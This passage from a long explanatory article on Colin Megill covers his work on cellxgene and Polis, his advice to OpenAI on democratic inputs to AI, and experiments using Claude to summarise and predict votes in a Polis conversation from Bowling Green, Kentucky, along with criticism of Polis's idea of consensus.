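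The main display is a map on which each cell is a dot, and cells with similar gene activity are usually close together. A biologist might first colour the dots by donor. If each donor's cells form a separate cluster, the map may reflect differences between donors or laboratory procedures instead of cell types. The biologist might then colour the dots by the activity of a gene typical of one cell type. They can also select two groups of cells, find which genes differ most between them, and label the groups for colleagues.

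The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, develops cellxgene. The project started in connection with the Human Cell Atlas, an international effort to catalogue the body's cells. The initiative also funds scientists who produce data about cells. Megill spoke at one of its computational biology meetings in April 2018, so he was probably working with the initiative by then.

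The 2021 paper groups its 22 authors by role, with no separate statement of their contributions. Megill is listed first among the four co-first authors, who are labelled "core team". The others are Bruce Martin, Charlotte Weaver and Sidney Bell, who had also worked on Nextstrain. The software's page on PyPI, a library of Python programs, credits Megill with "frontend & product design", Weaver and Martin with software engineering, and Bell with computational biology. The paper came out in April 2021, when Megill was also presenting the Polis paper at seminars.

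The initiative later built a public data library on top of the tool. *CZ CELLxGENE Discover* (Abdulla, Aevermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the library held data on 93.6 million unique cells by October 2024. Megill is one of the paper's 53 authors, nearly all listed alphabetically, so it is hard to tell from the list how much he contributed.

### Tables of cells and tables of votes

Megill describes all his work since 2011 as building open-source platforms for exploring "high dimensional spaces". In a table, each column is a dimension. The description fits cellxgene best, and it also fits Polis, although a conversation may have only a hundred or so columns. It fits Nextstrain less well because, although a genome has thousands of positions that can change, the software mainly works out which viruses descend from which. It fits the 2014 Ebola page least, since that page only tracked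 cases and deaths.

Polis was closed-source until 2016. Nextstrain has the same licence as Polis, while cellxgene's MIT licence also allows companies to build the code into closed products. Nextstrain's code was open, but in 2018 the site didn't let visitors download the raw genomes, because scientists were reluctant to give up control of them.

The two most similar projects are cellxgene and Polis. Both turn a large table into a two-dimensional map that places similar rows near each other, and both can identify the columns that distinguish a group. cellxgene compares a gene's activity in two groups of cells, much as Polis compares how often people inside and outside a group agree with a statement. Megill and colleagues write that cellxgene's design would work with any table of this form, so in principle it could display a Polis vote matrix.

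| | cellxgene | Polis |
|---|---|---|
| Row | A cell | A participant |
| Column | A gene | A statement |
| Entry | How active the gene is | Agree, disagree or pass |
| Source of the columns | The organism's genome | The convener and the participants |
| Who calculates the map | Scientists, with software of their choice | Polis |

The numbers in the gene table and the vote matrix mean different things. A zero in the gene table is a measurement, even if the equipment sometimes misses a gene that was active. A gap in the vote matrix usually means that the person never saw the statement, and Polis fills it with the average of other people's votes. Unlike genes, the statements in a conversation also depend on who takes part, what they write and what the moderator approves. Polis participants also look at the map, which cells can't do, and may change how they vote as a result.

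Biologists also have more ways than conveners to check a group. They can try a different map, or test in the laboratory whether the cells in a cluster behave differently. A convener can ask people more questions, but no experiment can establish that an opinion group is real in the way a cell type is.

The two tools also have different aims. A gene that is equally active in every cell type is usually of little use for telling the types apart, but in Polis, a statement that every group supports is the most valuable result.

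## Language models, AI companies and Megill's current role

Megill argued for wider use of AI in politics in the November 2018 interview with NetDem, four years before ChatGPT came out. He said that people underrated machine learning and how much it had already changed almost every field. He thought it would help them make sense of information that had been overwhelming them. He compared it to a hammer, which can do good or harm depending on who uses it. His example of harm was the facial recognition behind China's social credit system, which he called "objectively totalitarian, immoral, and dehumanizing". He argued that free societies needed to use the technology for democracy because totalitarian governments had already adopted it.

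Megill was using the term "AI" loosely, since Polis ran on standard statistics and didn't analyse language. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues, including Megill, write that language software around 2012 could not reliably capture the nuances of short texts, and that simpler methods were easier to explain. They changed their minds with the arrival of large language models (LLMs), text-trained AI systems that can summarise, classify and write prose.

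Before working with LLMs, Megill wanted to apply Polis's approach to social media. "'Coherent Mode' for the World's Public Square" (2022), by Megill, Barry and Small, compared Polis with Birdwatch, the Twitter feature, now called Community Notes, that lets users add context to misleading posts. Both favour text supported by people who usually disagree. The paper proposed using this kind of ranking for public debate on Twitter as well. Small and colleagues later wrote that Community Notes had built on Polis's method, though this is CompDem's own account.

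### Advising OpenAI

In early May 2023, Megill met seven OpenAI employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Billy Perrigo's TIME article *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’* (2024) reports that one of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted his help. Megill had long thought elections were a poor way to collect opinions, because voters have to fit all their beliefs into one vote every few years. According to the article, he was advising OpenAI on how deliberation software could help the public agree on rules for AI.

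On 25 May, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding such rules democratically. In OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), Zaremba and six colleagues listed Polis among nine examples that had inspired them, and thanked Megill and 22 other people. OpenAI was probably working on the $1 million programme before the meeting, since three weeks is a short time to plan one of that size. It is unclear how much of it was Megill's idea.

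Each team had to test its process on at least 500 people and release its code as open source. The suggested questions included when an AI assistant should give medical advice and whether it should stay neutral about the views of public figures. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, learned from their projects. Some of it applies to Polis. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, so any opinion map would show only what people thought at the time. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Three teams, like Polis, looked for proposals with support on both sides of a divide. One of them, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that more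 than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike supported, even on vaccine information. In every session, however, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team had two members when Reuters reported on it in January 2024. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. A model also ranked the answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec and deferred or rejected others.

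The survey had more practical effect than the grants, but it was less democratic by OpenAI's own standard. In 2023 the company defined a democratic process as one in which people exchange opinions, deliberate and decide on an outcome. The survey's participants ranked answers individually, and OpenAI did not ask them to approve the final changes. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* had already criticised the grant programme for giving its teams only an advisory role. OpenAI did not thank Megill in the 2025 publication, and nothing suggests he took part in the survey. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment.

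Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a more ambitious use of AI in November 2023, saying that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences," according to Perrigo's newsletter about the article. Five months earlier, Megill and his co-authors had objected to systems that take away people's chance to deliberate with one another.

### Testing Claude on Bowling Green

The June 2023 paper had nine authors, six from CompDem, including Megill, and three from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. They wanted to save labour, since a good report on a Polis conversation took dozens of hours of expert analysis. Most of their experiments used a 2018 conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky. CompDem and the local newspaper had asked residents what changes would make the area a better place to live, and about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 people took part.

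Claude first sorted the residents' statements into topics, and the results matched what the authors expected from their own analysis. Its summaries were weaker. The first version of Claude they used could read only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so they fed it the statements in batches and merged the results. In one summary, Claude reported that a group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis but didn't explain what the comments said. A later version could read the whole conversation at once and was much more specific. For example, it reported that one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue while the other leaned towards harsher sentences for drug users.

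The authors judged these summaries against their own knowledge of the data rather than scoring them systematically. A later study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 LLMs on opinions from 3,000 people and used ratings of the summaries from 4,500 people. The models persistently under-represented minority positions. This is a serious weakness for Polis because its consensus score is meant to stop majorities from drowning out small groups.

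The most surprising result was how well a language model could predict participants' votes. The researchers gave the model a person's past votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. In most cases it was at least 90% confident. The Bowling Green data were public, so the model may have been trained on some of them, which would make its predictions look better than they are.

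Polis could use such predictions to fill the gaps in the vote matrix. They would probably be more accurate than the averages it uses now, but Grossi's objection to the averages would apply to them too. The authors also expected the predictions to misrepresent people whose views don't follow the usual ideological lines. They suggested publishing the real and predicted totals side by side.

A government with a good enough model might be tempted to stop asking people what they think. Small and colleagues wrote that it would be "catastrophic" for deliberation if simulations replaced whole groups of people, and rejected the practice "on both ethical and performance grounds". In their own test, they had Claude vote on every statement and compared its probabilities of agreeing, disagreeing and passing with those of the two opinion groups. Claude was significantly closer to the more socially progressive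 group. It also passed less often than that group did, although its lack of experience living in Bowling Green might have been a reason to pass more often.

While thinking about how LLMs could help moderators, the authors changed their advice on moderation. CompDem had usually recommended removing off-topic and duplicate statements, but the authors had seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged how a topic was framed. They now wanted moderators to remove only abuse and let the software show similar statements less often. By that standard, Tang removed far too many statements in Taiwan.

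### Collective Constitutional AI

Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI, used Polis to help shape a model. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organisations invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own. The partners then trained a model on the resulting "constitution", a set of written principles that steer its behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls this a pilot, but it went further than OpenAI's grants, since OpenAI promised only that the results might inform later decisions.

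The project depended on software Megill had co-created, but it is unclear whether he worked on the project himself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the paper about the project, has seven authors, and Megill is not one of them. Two of the seven, Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, had co-written the Bowling Green paper with him, so the team already knew Polis well.

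### Consensus without discussion

In *Computing consensus* (2026), Janet Connor of Leiden University criticises both the Claude experiments and the idea of consensus behind Polis. She argues that consensus used to mean something people achieved by talking to each other, but Polis's developers treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that a computer can reveal. Political conflict then looks like noise that hides the pattern. Connor quotes a 2018 talk in which Small said that once you take out the "backroom dealings and horse trading", there are ideas that can bring opposing sides together.

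Connor's article grew out of a question from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The association tried Polis once and gave it up. De la Rive Box told Connor that the statements Polis had linked as consensus had no substantive connection, and that real consensus required people to talk in person. The association also worried about data protection because Polis is American, and was building its own alternative.

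This was one experiment, and Connor found no one else who had publicly made the same complaint. Gelauff reports that two Dutch ministries and several partners have been developing a Dutch version of Polis since 2023 and have several pilots running. But de la Rive Box pointed out a real limitation: Polis identifies individual statements with broad support without checking whether they are compatible. Residents could overwhelmingly support both widening every road and cutting the taxes that would pay for it.

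Connor's best evidence comes from Bowling Green. In one experiment, Claude wrote six statements as predictions of what would win consensus there. One began "We should advocate for better urban planning and transportation options." Connor compared them with the ten statements by residents that had the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. The residents complained that too many developers were "calling the shots" (143 agreed and 4 disagreed) and that cable companies were overcharging (446 to 14). They wanted officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it (509 to 23). These were demands of local government and companies, and a council could act on much of the list. Claude's statements were mostly about what "we" should do and gave a council very little to act on.

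The comparison is damaging for that experiment, and the paper had acknowledged that Claude's statements couldn't be tested without putting them to real participants. But Claude wrote them from its own short summary, which had already left out the street names and the cable companies. A model that read the whole conversation might do better.

The comparison also weakens Connor's broader claim that Polis removes conflict. The ten statements came from an ordinary Polis conversation, without a language model, and several are about money and power. Polis can evidently preserve a political conflict when most participants are on the same side. It is less clear that it can when participants are divided, because the statements that score well are then the ones that avoid the dispute.

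### Why Polis has no replies

According to Connor, Megill gave different audiences different reasons for the lack of a reply button. In a 2016 blog post, he wrote that removing replies "gets you a matrix", which humans analyse badly and machines analyse well. In 2022, at Bard College in New York, the journalist Steven Mazie asked him whether it was really a conversation if nobody answered anyone in words. Megill said that most people on social media read without writing, so a small minority produces most of the content. He said that writing is a "high-tax activity" while a click takes almost no effort, and that Polis is therefore designed to involve everyone who turns up.

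These reasons are compatible, and there is some evidence for the second. Small and colleagues report that around 90% of participants vote but never write a statement. A forum that relied on written replies would probably have no record of what many of them thought.

Both reasons explain how Polis can collect more opinions and process them more easily, but neither answers Connor's main objection. Connor doubts that the result is consensus if nobody has had to give reasons or listen to anyone else's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* makes the related point that platforms built on separate statements and votes may miss deeper engagement with people's reasoning.

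The Uber consultation offers a better defence, because the vote there was only preparation for in-person meetings. Connor notes that some of Polis's supporters already see it as a supplement to discussion. Nobody from CompDem responded when Connor tried to contact them, so Megill's answer to the criticism is unknown.

### Polis 2.0 and Megill's role today

Bowling Green used Polis again in 2025. Residents contributed 3,940 ideas, up from 896 statements in 2018, and 2,370 of the 2025 ideas (60%) had over 80% agreement. Hardly anyone could have voted on every idea, so each percentage reflects only the people who saw that idea. An idea can also have 80% agreement overall even though a small group opposes it, as with statement X in the twelve-person example.

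A local government can't work through 2,370 points of agreement one by one, and LLMs are an obvious tool for condensing them. That makes the weaknesses found in earlier tests more important, since a summary that drops minority views or specific complaints could change what officials think residents want. It is unclear what part, if any, Megill played in the 2025 consultation beyond co-creating the software.

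CompDem is also preparing a new version of Polis. A 2026 preview of its website lists Polis 2.0 and Polis Pro, with pricing and a self-hosted option. The nonprofit also asks for donations on the site to keep Polis free for everyone, so it probably hopes that some paying customers will help cover its costs.

Sources disagree on whether Polis uses LLMs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites it as a platform with LLM-based tools for synthesising opinions, while Connor writes that it does not currently use LLMs. They may be describing different versions. It is not known how much of Polis 2.0 Megill designed or programmed.

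The Computational Democracy Project still maintains Polis and hosts its main site, pol.is. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's register of open technology lists the nonprofit as the owner in its entry *The Computational Democracy Project*, last evaluated on 19 January 2026.

Megill's current position is less certain. His last recorded title is executive director of CompDem, in 2024. In May 2025 he was still promoting Polis, on a podcast about the future. The episode notes, The Futurists' *Colin Megill on Computational Democracy* (2025), call him the inventor of Polis, which leaves out Small and Bjorkegren, and don't mention a job. An undated speaker biography, mySociety's *Colin Megill*, describes him as co-founder of both Polis and CompDem. That is the safest description because it is true whether or not he still runs the nonprofit.
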